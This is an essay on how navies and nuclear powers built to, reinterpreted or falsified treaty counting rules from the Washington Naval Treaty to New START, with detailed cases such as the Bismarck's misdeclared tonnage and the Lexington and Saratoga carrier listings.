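# Evasion of counting rules in interwar naval and Cold War arms treaties, and its lessons for AI capability indicators

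## Counting rules and the ways round them

Arms control treaties limit military power by limiting something that officials can count, such as a warship's tonnage or a missile force's silos. In the 1930s Germany falsely told Britain that its new battleship "F", the future *Bismarck*, would displace 35,000 tons. The German navy's own figure, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), was 41,700 tons. States have also often kept their strength under such limits legally, by designing better ships at the permitted weight or building types that the treaty did not limit.

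The history runs from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, which lapsed in February 2026. Several laws now apply a similar device to AI. They identify the most powerful models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because there is no ready-made number for capability itself.

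### Why treaties count a stand-in

A counting rule is the treaty provision that sets out what counts, how to measure it and how much each item adds to a party's total. It usually relies on an indirect indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the capability the parties care about. For example, a government fears that a foreign fleet might win a battle, but the limit it can write into a treaty is on the fleet's tonnage.

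A usable indicator must be defined precisely enough that two honest people measuring the same object get the same number. It must also allow comparison between very different forces, and the other side must be able to check it. An indicator that meets all these requirements can still measure power poorly.

Even weight has to be defined. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the British disclosed that they had measured their battle fleet in "legend" tons, the Admiralty's own measure, and that it came to about 604,000 tons under the treaty's definition. According to the naval historian William Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones, and Naval Arms Limitation* (1991), this meant that the ratio of the British, American and Japanese battle fleets was closer to 6:5:3 than to the 5:5:3 the Americans had aimed for.

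Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, had proposed to measure whole navies by the tonnage of their battleships and battle cruisers. Japan wanted slightly more than 60 percent of the tonnage of the larger navies. In a November 1921 cable to Tokyo, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, Hughes replied that 60 percent was already liberal, since existing strength was closer to 50. The two governments could bargain over a ratio because, as far as Hughes knew, nobody contested the common unit.

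Tonnage still had obvious faults, and in 1929 the Americans tried to improve on it. President Herbert Hoover (1929) said in *The President's News Conference* that tonnage "does not represent the fighting strength of ships" and was only one of five or six factors. A day earlier in Geneva, his ambassador, Hugh Gibson, had defended tonnage limits by category of ship as the simplest and most practical method, while granting that they did not measure strength exactly. Gibson also offered to consider a formula that accounted for a ship's age, size and gun calibre.

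The practical problem was that the US Navy wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns and long range, while Britain, with bases around the world and long trade routes to patrol, wanted many smaller ones with 6-inch guns. A "yardstick" would convert one kind into the other, using weights for features such as gun size and age. Rear Admiral Hilary Jones, the US Navy's authority on arms limitation, valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun, because crews could fire it faster and it was just as effective at normal battle ranges. Jones thought a cruiser kept 60 percent of its value at the end of a twenty-year life. The General Board, the navy's council of senior officers, put it at 50 percent. On age alone, a 10,000-ton cruiser at the end of its life would count as 6,000 tons by Jones's figure and 5,000 by the Board's. The Americans kept their values secret from the British during the negotiations.

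The Board disliked the formula. It considered the weights for age and guns subjective, and tonnage by category the most dependable measure. TIME reported that the League of Nations commission Gibson had addressed adjourned without debating the idea. By September the President and the Board were arguing over whether the British had abandoned the yardstick. Henry Stimson, by then Secretary of State, later recalled Jones dismissing it as camouflage. The London treaty of 1930 went back to tons by category and used gun calibre only to divide cruisers into two classes. Braisted credits the yardstick with bringing the two governments back to negotiation, which is a fair defence of it as diplomacy, but they never settled who would set the weights needed to make it work as a measurement.

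### The vocabulary of ships and missiles

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside when afloat, which equals the weight of the ship and everything aboard. It changes with every load of fuel or shells, so the negotiators of 1922 had to specify which load to count. They used standard displacement, which is the displacement of a ship complete and equipped for war but without fuel or reserve feed water, the spare water for its boilers. The unit is the long ton of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kg). Draught is the depth of the hull below the waterline. A heavier ship sits deeper, so a navy that understates displacement has reason to understate draught too. The German file lists a notified draught of 7.90 metres for "F" and a true draught of 8.69 metres.

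In these treaties, gun calibre is the inner diameter of the barrel. Doubling it makes a shell roughly eight times as heavy, because the shell gets longer as well as wider. The 1922 treaty defined its most important class, the capital ship, as any warship other than an aircraft carrier that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns with a calibre above 8 inches.

The nuclear treaties deal mainly with ballistic missiles, which burn their fuel in the first minutes and then coast to the target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and has a range above 5,500 km, roughly the shortest distance between the continental United States and the Soviet Union. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine. A launcher is the silo, tube or vehicle that fires the missile. The warhead is the explosive charge. It sits inside a reentry vehicle, a shell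 that survives the fall through the atmosphere. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and aims each at its own target.

A cruise missile flies on wings like a small unmanned aircraft, under power most of the way. An air-launched cruise missile (ALCM) lets a bomber attack from far outside the target's defences. "Heavy bomber" is harder to define, and negotiators defined it differently each time. The text of SALT II, in the National Academies' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, lists existing types by name, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95. It adds future types that could do the same job as well or better, and any bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km. Twelve years later, START counted a bomber as heavy if it had a range above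 8,000 km or was equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Glossary of Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Terms*. The same glossary defines a warhead as "a unit of account" for counting towards the treaty's limit of 6,000, so in START the word no longer meant a physical object.

States checked compliance by "national technical means", which were their own satellites, radars and listening posts, used without entering the other side's territory. The National Reconnaissance Office, the US agency for spy satellites, traces the phrase to the test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Under SALT II each side agreed not to interfere with the other's equipment or use deliberate concealment to defeat it. Officials distinguished monitoring, which is collecting data, from verification, which is judging what the data mean and what to do about them, as *The START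 Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982) explained for the US Congress.

These means of checking shaped what the treaties counted. A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads are on the missile inside. Lowenthal knew of no sure way to count them except physical inspection, which the Soviet Union would probably have refused and the United States perhaps as well. Partly for this reason, SALT I limited launchers, which each side could monitor. Edward Rowny, who negotiated for the United States in the next round, came to think this was a mistake. "Launchers don't kill", he says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*; the warheads do, and the Soviet Union was putting more of them on each missile.

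### The agreements

| Year | Agreement | Parties | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | Versailles | Germany and the Allied powers | German warships by type, with a tonnage cap on each replacement |
| 1922 | Washington | United States, British Empire, Japan, France, Italy | Total tons of capital ships and carriers; tons and gun calibre of each ship |
| 1930 | London | The same five, France and Italy only in part | Added total tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
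| 1935 | Anglo-German | Britain, Germany | Total German tons, at 35 percent of the British total |
| 1936 | London | United States, Britain, France | Tons and gun calibre of each ship, with no totals |
| 1937 | Anglo-German | Britain, Germany | Tons and gun calibre of each ship, as in London 1936 |
| 1972 | SALT I | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers of ICBMs and SLBMs |
| 1979 | SALT II (never in force) | United States, Soviet Union | Launchers and heavy bombers, with lower limits for MIRVs and ALCMs |
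| 1987 | INF | United States, Soviet Union | Ground-launched missiles of 500 to 5,500 km range and their launchers, reduced to zero |
| 1991 | START | United States, Soviet Union (later four successor states) | Deployed missiles with their launchers, heavy bombers, and the warheads attributed to them |
| 2010 | New START | United States, Russia | Launchers, deployed missiles, heavy bombers; warheads actually on missiles, and one per bomber |

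Some of these rules cap a party's total and others cap the size of each item, and the type of cap determines how a party can get round it. Where a treaty limits the size of each ship but not the number of ships, a navy can build as many ships of the maximum size as it can afford. The 1936 treaty left its signatories free to do this. According to a statement to the US Senate, reproduced by ibiblio, this was because Britain and the United States were the only naval powers at the conference willing to renew the limits on totals.

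SALT I counted a submarine missile tube as one launcher whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. It allowed the United States up to 710 tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union up to 950 on 62, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*, and it let both modernise the missiles inside.

### Four kinds of conduct

Suppose two neighbouring states agree to keep forty field guns each, none heavier than two tons, and the treaty specifies weighing each gun without its carriage.

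*Building to the limit* means designing an item to get the most capability out of the permitted count. For example, a foundry casts a gun of exactly two tons that outranges the old three-ton model. This is lawful, and any competent designer will do it. A negotiator who assumes that guns of a given weight will keep performing as they do today is making a forecast, probably without realizing it.

*Exploiting the definition* means interpreting the wording of a counting rule so that real capability goes uncounted. Here the foundry moves the recoil gear from the gun to the carriage, where the scale does not register it. The two sides often dispute whether this is lawful, with the owner citing the text and the neighbour citing what both understood when they signed.

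*Moving outside the count* means putting effort into a type, size or category that the rule does not limit, as when the army stops buying guns and buys rockets. This too is normally lawful, and it may be the hardest of the four to prevent, since no treaty covers everything. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) that the 1922 limits on battleships only redirected the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines. He calls these unconstrained, which is slightly too strong for the cruisers, because the treaty limited their individual size but not their number. The New York Review of Books carried a similar argument that SALT I, by limiting only ballistic missile launchers, probably gave the United States some incentive to go ahead with cruise missiles.

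*False declaration* means reporting a figure known to be untrue, as when an army weighs a gun at three tons and writes down two. This is a violation. A shipyard that misses its target weight by accident and reports the design figure in good faith has not made a false declaration, though an overweight ship may still break the treaty's limit.

Treaty drafters have tried to prevent lawful ways round the counting rules with a general clause. In Article XII of SALT II, each party "undertakes not to circumvent the provisions of this Treaty", but the article does not define circumvention. Rowny complained that the Soviet Union was circumventing the *intent* of the agreement, and a Soviet lawyer could have conceded that while denying that the Soviet Union had circumvented its provisions.

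### False figures and true ones that stop measuring

Germany gave a wrong figure for "F", and a surveyor with access to the dock could have shown that. But inspection doesn't help when an indicator is reported truthfully and no longer tracks capability, because inspectors would find every reported item accurate. Fixing that problem requires a new counting rule, and the party that gains from the old rule has to agree to the change.

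When American officials signed SALT I, they understood that their own forces could gain reentry vehicles without adding launchers. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of US briefing notes, records that fitting MIRVs would take the Minuteman force, the main American ICBMs, from about 1,100 reentry vehicles to about 2,100, with no plans to add land-based launchers. A Soviet count of silos would have been accurate before and after the change but would not have shown the increase.

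Negotiators sometimes knowingly accept such a gap. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry many. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) calculated that, for the forces of 2010, the treaty's rules would count about 1,650 of 2,100 American warheads and about 1,740 of 2,600 Russian ones. The United States had wanted to count the actual number of bomber weapons, but that would have meant inspecting the storage bunkers at bomber bases, and Russia refused. The Arms Control Association pointed out that inspectors could not have counted weapons on the aircraft either, because neither country normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers.

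## 1922: the Washington treaty's definition of displacement and how its authors read it

The Washington conference agreed on the maximum size of a battleship before it agreed on how to measure it. The history website Navy General Board follows the bargaining over size through a British diplomat's minutes. Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes's opening plan would have scrapped. Hughes replied that if the *Mutsu* stayed, the United States and Britain would have to build too. Arthur Balfour, the leading British delegate, asked for two ships of a huge new design called G3. Hughes thought they would upset his plan for equal American and British fleets and held out for 35,000 tons. On 14 December 1921 Balfour gave way, accepting two ships of that size and giving up four older battleships in exchange.

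The three delegations probably did not mean the same thing by a ton, although their naval officers had compared calculations. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State of a Conversation with Ambassador Jusserand* (1921) records Hughes telling the French ambassador that the officers had found no important difference in the figures and had disagreed only about counting unfinished ships. Yet the British were using their own "legend" tons, as they disclosed six years later. A cable of 4 January 1922, in the Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922), reported that the conference's naval experts had agreed on "a standard ton". If the cable is right, the conference agreed on the unit three weeks after it agreed on the number of tons.

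The choice of measure could change a ship's stated displacement by thousands of tons. *G3 and Nelson*, an essay on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, gives the G3 design as 48,000 tons. The two ships Britain built instead, *Nelson* and *Rodney*, were 35,000-ton ships under the treaty. The essay puts the real difference at about 10,000 tons rather than 13,000, because the two figures measure different things.

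According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), the Americans objected to the obvious common measure, a ship's weight with a fixed share (all, two thirds or half) of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions aboard. They objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed much more fuel than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. Suppose an American battleship needs 6,000 tons of fuel and an Italian one 3,000. If fuel counts towards the 35,000-ton limit, the American designer has 29,000 tons left for hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italian has 32,000. If fuel doesn't count, both have 35,000.

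The American ship would still be somewhat weaker, since its tanks and the larger hull around them do count, but the gap would be much smaller. The same treaty gave the Americans another reason to care about range by barring them from building new bases or fortifications on their Pacific islands beyond Hawaii.

### The definition, clause by clause

The treaty defines standard displacement in a single sentence in Chapter II, Part 4, which is printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922). The sentence describes a ship with full magazines, a full crew and empty fuel tanks. No ship would ever be seen in that condition, so naval architects had to calculate its standard displacement. Any weight the definition included left the designer less for the rest of the ship, while weight it excluded, such as fuel, did not count toward the treaty limit.

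The treaty measured displacement with the ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". The hull, armour and machinery all counted, so lighter fittings or a lighter engine of the same power left more tons for armour. *Nelson* and *Rodney* had decks of Douglas fir instead of the usual teak to save weight. The crew also counted but added little. The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, or 200 tons for a crew of 1,400.

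The definition next listed "all armament and ammunition", but the treaty set no number of shells per gun. A navy that planned on 80 rounds per gun would report a lower displacement than one that planned on 100, even with the same guns in the same hull. The definition also counted provisions and drinking water for the crew without saying for how many days. Both omissions let a navy report a lower displacement by assuming a shorter war cruise.

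The list ended with stores and gear of all kinds that were "intended to be carried in war". This wording stopped a navy from weighing its ships in peacetime trim, with half the stores ashore. It also made the count depend on the owner's intentions, which are much harder to establish than the weight of a gun.

The definition expressly excluded only fuel and reserve feed water. Both give a ship range, since feed water replaces what the boilers lose on a long passage. The treaty let every navy extend its ships' range while adding little to their counted displacement, although the Americans had the most use for the extra range.

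The treaty measured displacement in long tons. France listed its old battleships in metric tons, which are slightly smaller. The treaty converted them, so the 221,170 metric tons France kept counted as about 217,700 long tons.

A more important provision exempted ships already afloat. They kept their existing ratings under each country's own system of measurement, and only ships completed later had to use the new standard. Since the treaty also stopped nearly all new capital ships for ten years, most of the ships counted in the ratio kept their old national ratings throughout that time. In 1929 a member of the House of Commons asked whether the Admiralty would convert the figures for its older ships so they could be compared with foreign ones. The reply was that the official Navy List gave standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty (Hansard, the record of parliamentary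 debates, 1929). Conversion seems likely to have made the British battle fleet look heavier, although the questioner assumed it would make all the old ships look considerably lighter. The treaty listed the fleet at 580,450 tons at first, and at 558,950 once the two new ships had replaced the four old ones, while the figure disclosed at Geneva in 1927 was about 604,000.

### The limits

| Class | Largest ship (tons) | Largest gun | Total for each navy (tons) |
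|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 | 16-inch | United States and British Empire 525,000 each; Japan 315,000; France and Italy 175,000 each |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000, or 33,000 for up to two ships | 8-inch | United States and British Empire 135,000 each; Japan 81,000; France and Italy 60,000 each |
| Other warships | 10,000 | 8-inch | None |

Each country's total for capital ships equals a whole number of 35,000-ton ships: fifteen each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. A navy could have more ships within its total by making them smaller. The totals governed replacements, so older ships above the individual limit, such as the British *Hood* at 41,200 tons, could stay.

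Carriers needed their own class because they were clearly going to outgrow 10,000 tons. The limits on their guns kept a navy from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier. A carrier with any guns above 6 inches could have no more than ten guns, not counting anti-aircraft guns and those of 5 inches or less. The maximum was eight for the two larger carriers allowed under the 33,000-ton exception, which let a navy save money by converting two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap.

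The conference failed to agree on totals for smaller ships. Britain thought it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and the dispute grew so heated that the delegates gave up on totals. They settled for a limit on each ship, modelled on the British *Hawkins* class. France blocked a British attempt to ban submarines.

### Notification without inspection

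The only check on new ships was a duty to report them. When a navy replaced a capital ship or carrier, it had to tell the other parties when its government authorized the new ship and when it laid the keel, and give the ship's standard displacement, length at the waterline, greatest beam at or below the waterline, and mean draught at standard displacement. It had to report the displacement and dimensions again on completion. A party did not have to report cruisers it built for its own navy, although it did have to report the particulars of any warship its yards built for a country outside the treaty.

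The dimensions were useful because they constrain the weight. Multiplying length, beam and draught gives the volume of a box around the underwater hull. A ship's hull fills perhaps 60 percent of that box, and 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh one long ton. A hull 700 feet long and 100 feet wide, with a draught of 30 feet, therefore displaces about 36,000 tons:

700 × 100 × 30 × 0.6 ÷ 35 = 36,000

If its owner reports a draught of 28 feet, the same calculation gives 33,600 tons. A foreign naval attaché could estimate length and beam from a photograph, but draught was much harder to check. The treaty asked for the draught at standard displacement, and no ship ever floated in that condition. Even an attaché who read the draught marks on the bow would have had to subtract an unknown weight of fuel.

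The treaty gave no party the right to board another's ships and measure them, and it set up no court or commission to decide what its words meant. It provided for conferences to reconsider its terms, but a government's own reading stood unless another government objected. *Naval Gazing* estimates, in a comment below its essay on the treaty, that a navy could hide perhaps 30 percent excess weight behind false draught figures before the cheating became obvious. This is an enthusiast's estimate, but on a 35,000-ton ship it would come to more than 10,000 tons.

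The drafters took much more care over scrapping. Their rules listed what a navy had to remove from a condemned ship, including the guns, rangefinders and wireless sets, and gave it six months to make the ship unfit for war and eighteen to finish scrapping it. Anyone could see whether a ship still had its turrets, but not how much its stores weighed.

In January 1931 Commander Bellairs, a member of the House of Commons, asked the Admiralty four questions about how much it knew of the other navies' figures, covering stores, provisions, ammunition and crews. The Admiralty replied that it had "no reason to suppose" that any party left out its full war equipment from stores, and it said much the same about crews (Hansard, 1931).

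The Admiralty did not know how many days' provisions the other parties counted, how many rounds per gun, what a round weighed in their navies, or how much they allowed per man. Britain's own allowance for provisions varied slightly by type of ship, according to what experience had shown to be enough. Nine years after the treaty was signed, the Admiralty trusted the other parties' figures but lacked the numbers to recalculate them, so it couldn't have told an honest difference in assumptions from a false declaration. The treaty didn't oblige anyone to supply those numbers, and its wording left them open to interpretation. Bellairs took the wording to mean magazines filled to capacity, while the Admiralty counted its "usual standard number of rounds" and built its magazines to fit.

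### The *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

The United States used the carrier exception to convert two unfinished capital ships, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, but its designers could not make them effective carriers on 33,000 tons. For the extra weight, the navy relied on Chapter II, Part 3 of the treaty, which barred parties from reconstructing "retained capital ships or aircraft carriers" except to protect them against air or submarine attack. For that purpose, a navy could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship, as deck armour or as bulges, which are extra compartments along the side of the hull that absorb a torpedo's blast. The Americans held that this allowance also covered the two conversions. According to Naval Gazing, the navy's books listed the ships at 33,000 tons "with an asterisk" for nearly their whole careers, although they displaced about 36,000.

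The American reading has some support. The paragraph mentions carriers by name. The treaty's list of ships to be retained contains no carriers, so a "retained" carrier cannot simply mean one on the list. The paragraph also lets navies add protection to "existing tonnage", and both hulls were at least partly built when the treaty was signed. Turning a half-built capital ship into a carrier is a kind of reconstruction. It would also be strange to let a navy protect its old battleships against torpedoes but not its largest carriers.

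The case against applying the allowance to these two ships seems stronger. Article IX, which created the exception, limited them to "not more than 33,000 tons" each, already 6,000 tons above the normal maximum. Article VIII refers to carrier tonnage "in existence or building", which suggests that the drafters did not count a ship under construction as existing. An allowance for improving finished ships does not naturally apply to a ship that is still being designed.

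Even if the Americans were entitled to the extra weight, their listing did not follow the treaty's wording. Any ship completed later was to "be rated at its displacement tonnage when in the standard condition", so the navy should have listed each ship at 36,000 tons and claimed the allowance separately. Listing them at 33,000 tons each also left the United States 6,000 more tons for other carriers, because the pair used up 66,000 tons of its 135,000-ton carrier limit instead of 72,000.

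This boldly exploited the definition. If the asterisk told readers about the allowance, however, the declaration was not false in the ordinary sense, because they could add the 3,000 tons back. They could also dispute the allowance, which they could hardly have done if it had been secret.

The same paragraph of the treaty also prohibited changes to the "calibre, number or general type of mounting" of an old ship's main guns, but did not mention the angle to which they could be raised. Raising the guns higher gave them more range, which the old ships needed as gunnery control improved, and added almost nothing to the ship's tonnage. Naval Gazing reports that Britain and the United States at first disagreed about whether the treaty permitted the change, but that both eventually accepted it. The deck armour that the treaty permitted as protection against bombs also helped against shells falling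 steeply at long range, which the delegates seem not to have noticed.

### Water in the hull

The definition counted the crew's drinking water and excluded reserve feed water, but mentioned no other water. This left unclear whether to count the water in ships such as *Nelson* and *Rodney*, which had compartments inside the hull meant to be filled with water as protection against torpedoes.

A navy wishing to leave this water out could point to the words "equipped ready for sea". The ship could sail with the compartments empty and fill them from the sea when it expected a fight, and seawater is hardly equipment or stores. But a ship that needs the water for protection is not ready for war without it. The drafters could also exclude such water when they wanted to. The 1930 definition of submarine displacement, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*,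 leaves out "ballast water of any kind". The 1936 treaty, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, repeated the old wording for surface ships without that exclusion.

It is less certain that Britain relied on this argument. The blog Naval Gazing says that it did, leaving 2,870 tons of water in each ship out of the count and trying to hide this from the other parties, most of whom noticed anyway. The blog makes this claim in a footnote and also mentions the trick of keeping such compartments dry most of the time to avoid counting them, but it cites no source for either. An accusation of concealment needs better evidence, from the Admiralty's papers or a history based on them, so the British case should be treated as an allegation.

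### The *North Carolina*'s shells

The ammunition clause produced a clearer example in the American battleship *North Carolina*, designed from 1935 onwards. At one stage the designers planned to mount twelve 14-inch guns on 35,000 tons, which left very little weight to spare. American battleships traditionally carried 100 rounds for each gun and another 100 for the ship, or 1,300 in this case. Naval Gazing's *The North Carolina Class* (2019) reports that the designers first dropped the extra 100 and then cut the total to 900. They left the other 400 shells out of the load that counted under the treaty but kept space to carry them in wartime.

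A 14-inch shell weighed roughly 1,500 pounds, so the 400 missing shells weighed nearly 270 tons, plus their propellant. This is less than one percent of the ship's weight. The navy later changed the design, and the finished ship had nine 16-inch guns. NavWeaps lists about 148 rounds stowed per gun of this type, well above the traditional 100, but this does not show how many the navy would have counted.

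The best defence of the American method rests on the treaty's grammar. The phrase "intended to be carried in war" comes at the end of a long list and may apply only to the stores and implements just before it. In that case "all armament and ammunition" could mean whatever load a navy normally assigned to the ship. The treaty gave no other figure, and the Admiralty also counted its usual number of rounds. A navy could also argue that empty space weighs nothing, and that any ship might take on extra shells in an emergency.

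But the British built their magazines to hold the number they counted, so they had no reserved space to explain. And when Bellairs asked what kind of service "fully manned" referred to, the Admiralty answered that it meant war service, "as stated in the definition". It was applying the definition's words about war to the crew, which is mentioned near the start of the sentence. On that reading, the words also cover the ammunition, and the American position becomes hard to defend, because a navy that reserves space for wartime shells presumably intends to carry them in war.

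## 1922–1938: ships designed to the limit and types the limits missed

Designers could gain far more under the treaties through good engineering, which broke no rules, than by leaving shells out of the count. Admirals could also order types of ship that the treaties did not limit.

Navies soon treated the cruiser limit as a target. The limit was based on Britain's *Hawkins* class, which Military Wiki's *Heavy cruiser* describes as enlarged light cruisers of just under 10,000 tons with seven 7.5-inch guns. Most navies had been building much smaller cruisers, but after the treaty all five signatories built ships of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which became known as treaty cruisers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) argued that nothing in the war had justified such a ship for the European navies. It said the Americans felt they needed one because the treaty allowed no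 bigger or stronger cruiser and because other navies had it.

The treaty was probably not the only cause. American designers had begun planning an answer to the *Hawkins* class before the conference met, and a cruiser that had to cross the Pacific needed a big hull anyway. The U.S. Naval Institute's *What Naval Building Program Means Design* (1928) assumed that the largest permitted ship would suit the navy best. Without a treaty, the Americans might have built even larger ships. The limit seems a better explanation for France and Italy, which had been building fast light cruisers for much shorter distances.

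### Trading within 10,000 tons

At a fixed total weight, every extra ton of guns means a ton less of something else. *Machinery Weights in Modern Warships*, a British naval engineering paper of the period, applied this to reports about foreign ships. If two 10,000-ton cruisers have the same speed and armour but one carries more guns, the designers of the more heavily armed one have given up something less visible, such as durable engines or fast loading.

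The first American treaty cruisers were the *Pensacola* and the *Salt Lake City*. Each had ten 8-inch guns, a top speed of 32.5 knots and a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 15 knots, according to History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers*. Their armour was 4 inches thick beside the magazines and 2.5 inches beside the machinery, too little to stop the 8-inch shells of another treaty cruiser. Scientific American's *The Treaty Cruiser*, from November 1926, was subtitled "High Speed and Heavy Battery Offset By Poor Protection".

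The General Board made much the same choice for the next classes. *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933* (Price, 1989), which uses the records of the Board's hearings, reports that it wanted as many large guns as possible, four aircraft and a range of 10,000 miles, and accepted armour that would stop only 5-inch shells. Rear Admiral G. H. Rock, of the bureau that designed the hulls, was worried about the armour. The Board thought that only a battleship or another 8-inch cruiser could get within range, but every major navy was building 8-inch cruisers. In 1930 the Board also dropped the torpedo tubes to make room for more 5-inch guns, aircraft, armour and boilers. Japan kept torpedoes on its cruisers, and American crews suffered as a result in the Solomon Islands during the Second World War.

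Britain's *Suffolk*, a contemporary of the *Pensacola*, had eight 8-inch guns and was about a knot slower. Its tall hull suited long patrols on the trade routes. TIME reported that the *Suffolk* came just within 10,000 tons without stores, water, fuel or ammunition, and that thousands of its parts were made of aluminium instead of the usual heavier metal. The treaty counted stores and ammunition, so the ship broke it if that report was accurate, but TIME probably misstated the treaty's definition of tonnage.

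### The price of saving weight

The 1928 article on design lists the main ways to save weight. Welding the plates instead of riveting them saved the weight of the rivets and the straps covering the joints, though the designers did not yet trust welding for the main girders of the hull. Aluminium alloys could replace steel in the walls of cabins and storerooms, and steam at higher pressure gave more power from machinery of the same weight.

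Saving a ton of hull weight reduced a ship's displacement by more than a ton, because a heavier hull needs bigger engines to keep its speed and more armour to cover its length, and these in turn need a bigger hull. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Welding Versus Riveting New Construction* (1937) estimated the total effect at two to four times the original weight, so welding that took 100 tons out of a hull would save 200 to 400 tons of displacement. The article expressed doubt that welding was cheaper than riveting, and suggested building two sister ships, one by each method, to compare the costs.

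The Admiralty was already doing this with two minesweepers at Devonport. Brown reports in *Early Welding for the Royal Navy* that welding saved about 10 percent of the *Seagull*'s structural weight and cost less than riveting, although the work took slightly longer than on the riveted *Leda*. In the carrier *Ark Royal*, welding saved about 500 tons, half the weight of the ship's armament. The builders found that it cost slightly more than riveting there, partly because the heat bent the plates and straightening them was expensive. Britain had designed the *Ark Royal* to 22,000 tons, a limit it hoped to get into the next treaty. The treaty set the limit at 23,000 tons, too late for the designers to use the extra 1,000.

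Some ways of saving weight were hard to combine. British designers of the 1920s relied on high-tensile steel and aluminium, which Brown says were almost impossible to weld at the time. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Its Increasing Importance* (1928), an aluminium beam also sags about three times as far as a similar steel one under the same load, so the designer has to make it deeper or thicker and loses part of the weight saving.

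Working a cruiser's boilers harder saved little weight. The British engineering paper compared cruiser boilers with destroyer boilers, which burned 30 to 40 percent more oil for each square foot of heating surface. Working the boilers that hard saved about one pound per horsepower, or 2 percent of the machinery's weight. For a ship with the *Pensacola*'s 107,000 horsepower, this comes to 48 tons. The boilers also wore out sooner and used more fuel.

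The treaty also distorted the choice of engines by leaving fuel out of the tonnage count. Suppose that 100 tons of better turbines and heaters would save 300 tons of fuel on a long voyage. Without a treaty, a navy would fit them. Under the treaty, the 100 tons had to come out of the guns or armour, while saving 300 tons of fuel freed no counted weight. The paper notes this problem but treats reliability as the greatest concern, because it "cannot be directly measured" and becomes apparent only after years of service.

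When the first American treaty cruisers went to sea, their captains complained of vibration in the engine rooms, too little armour and too little space for ammunition. The commander of the US Fleet was more troubled by their rolling, which kept them from launching and recovering their aircraft. Without aircraft to report where the shells fell, the ships could not use the long range of their guns. The rolling was probably due more to weight high in the ships than to thin plating. The designers had put the *Pensacola*'s heavy three-gun turrets above its lighter two-gun turrets, and its masts were heavy too.

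After all these sacrifices, the *Pensacola* came out at 9,097 tons, about 900 below the 10,000-ton limit. The navy had offered its builders bonuses for saving weight, and the designers had kept a wide margin for fear of exceeding the limit. The first eight American treaty cruisers were all roughly 1,000 tons light and could have carried the difference as armour. Nobody knows a ship's exact weight until it floats, so a navy that means to obey the limit has to aim below it. The United States could not use these tons later to build another 8-inch cruiser, because the London treaty of 1930 limited the number of such ships as well as their total tonnage.

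### Numbers, small carriers and tenders

The 1922 treaty let each navy build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it liked. TIME reported in the 1920s that Britain and especially Japan were rapidly adding light cruisers and submarines. According to a 1928 article, Japan had built or begun 51 destroyers since the war, France 44, Italy 28 and Britain 11. The United States had begun none, but it still had 274 from the war. Destroyers wore out quickly, so navies would have built some of these ships without a treaty, and it is hard to tell how much effort the battleship limits diverted to them.

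At Geneva in 1927, the three largest navies tried to agree on a limit for total cruiser tonnage. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) explains why they failed. The Americans proposed about 250,000 tons, which fit their own plans. Britain still wanted its seventy cruisers, which would have needed at least twice that tonnage even under its own proposal to limit most of them to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns.

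The treaty limited the total tonnage of carriers but defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count. Japan had already used about two thirds of its 81,000 tons on the converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*, and in November 1929 it laid down the *Ryujo*, a carrier of about 8,000 tons. This was a pure case of moving outside the count, and it was lawful. Five months later the London treaty extended the definition to any such ship "whatever its displacement". Since the *Ryujo* would now count anyway, the Japanese navy added a second hangar to carry more aircraft. The finished ship was top-heavy and soon needed rebuilding.

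Listing the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each left the Americans with 69,000 tons of their own total. Naval aviators wanted carriers of 13,800 tons, exactly a fifth of that. By 1931 it was clear that the first of these, the *Ranger*, would be too small and too slow to work with the fleet. The Board then chose two ships of 19,900 tons and one of 13,400, which with the *Ranger* made 67,000, as Price reports. The navy could not have built all four to these designs without the 6,000 tons it had gained from the way it listed the two converted ships.

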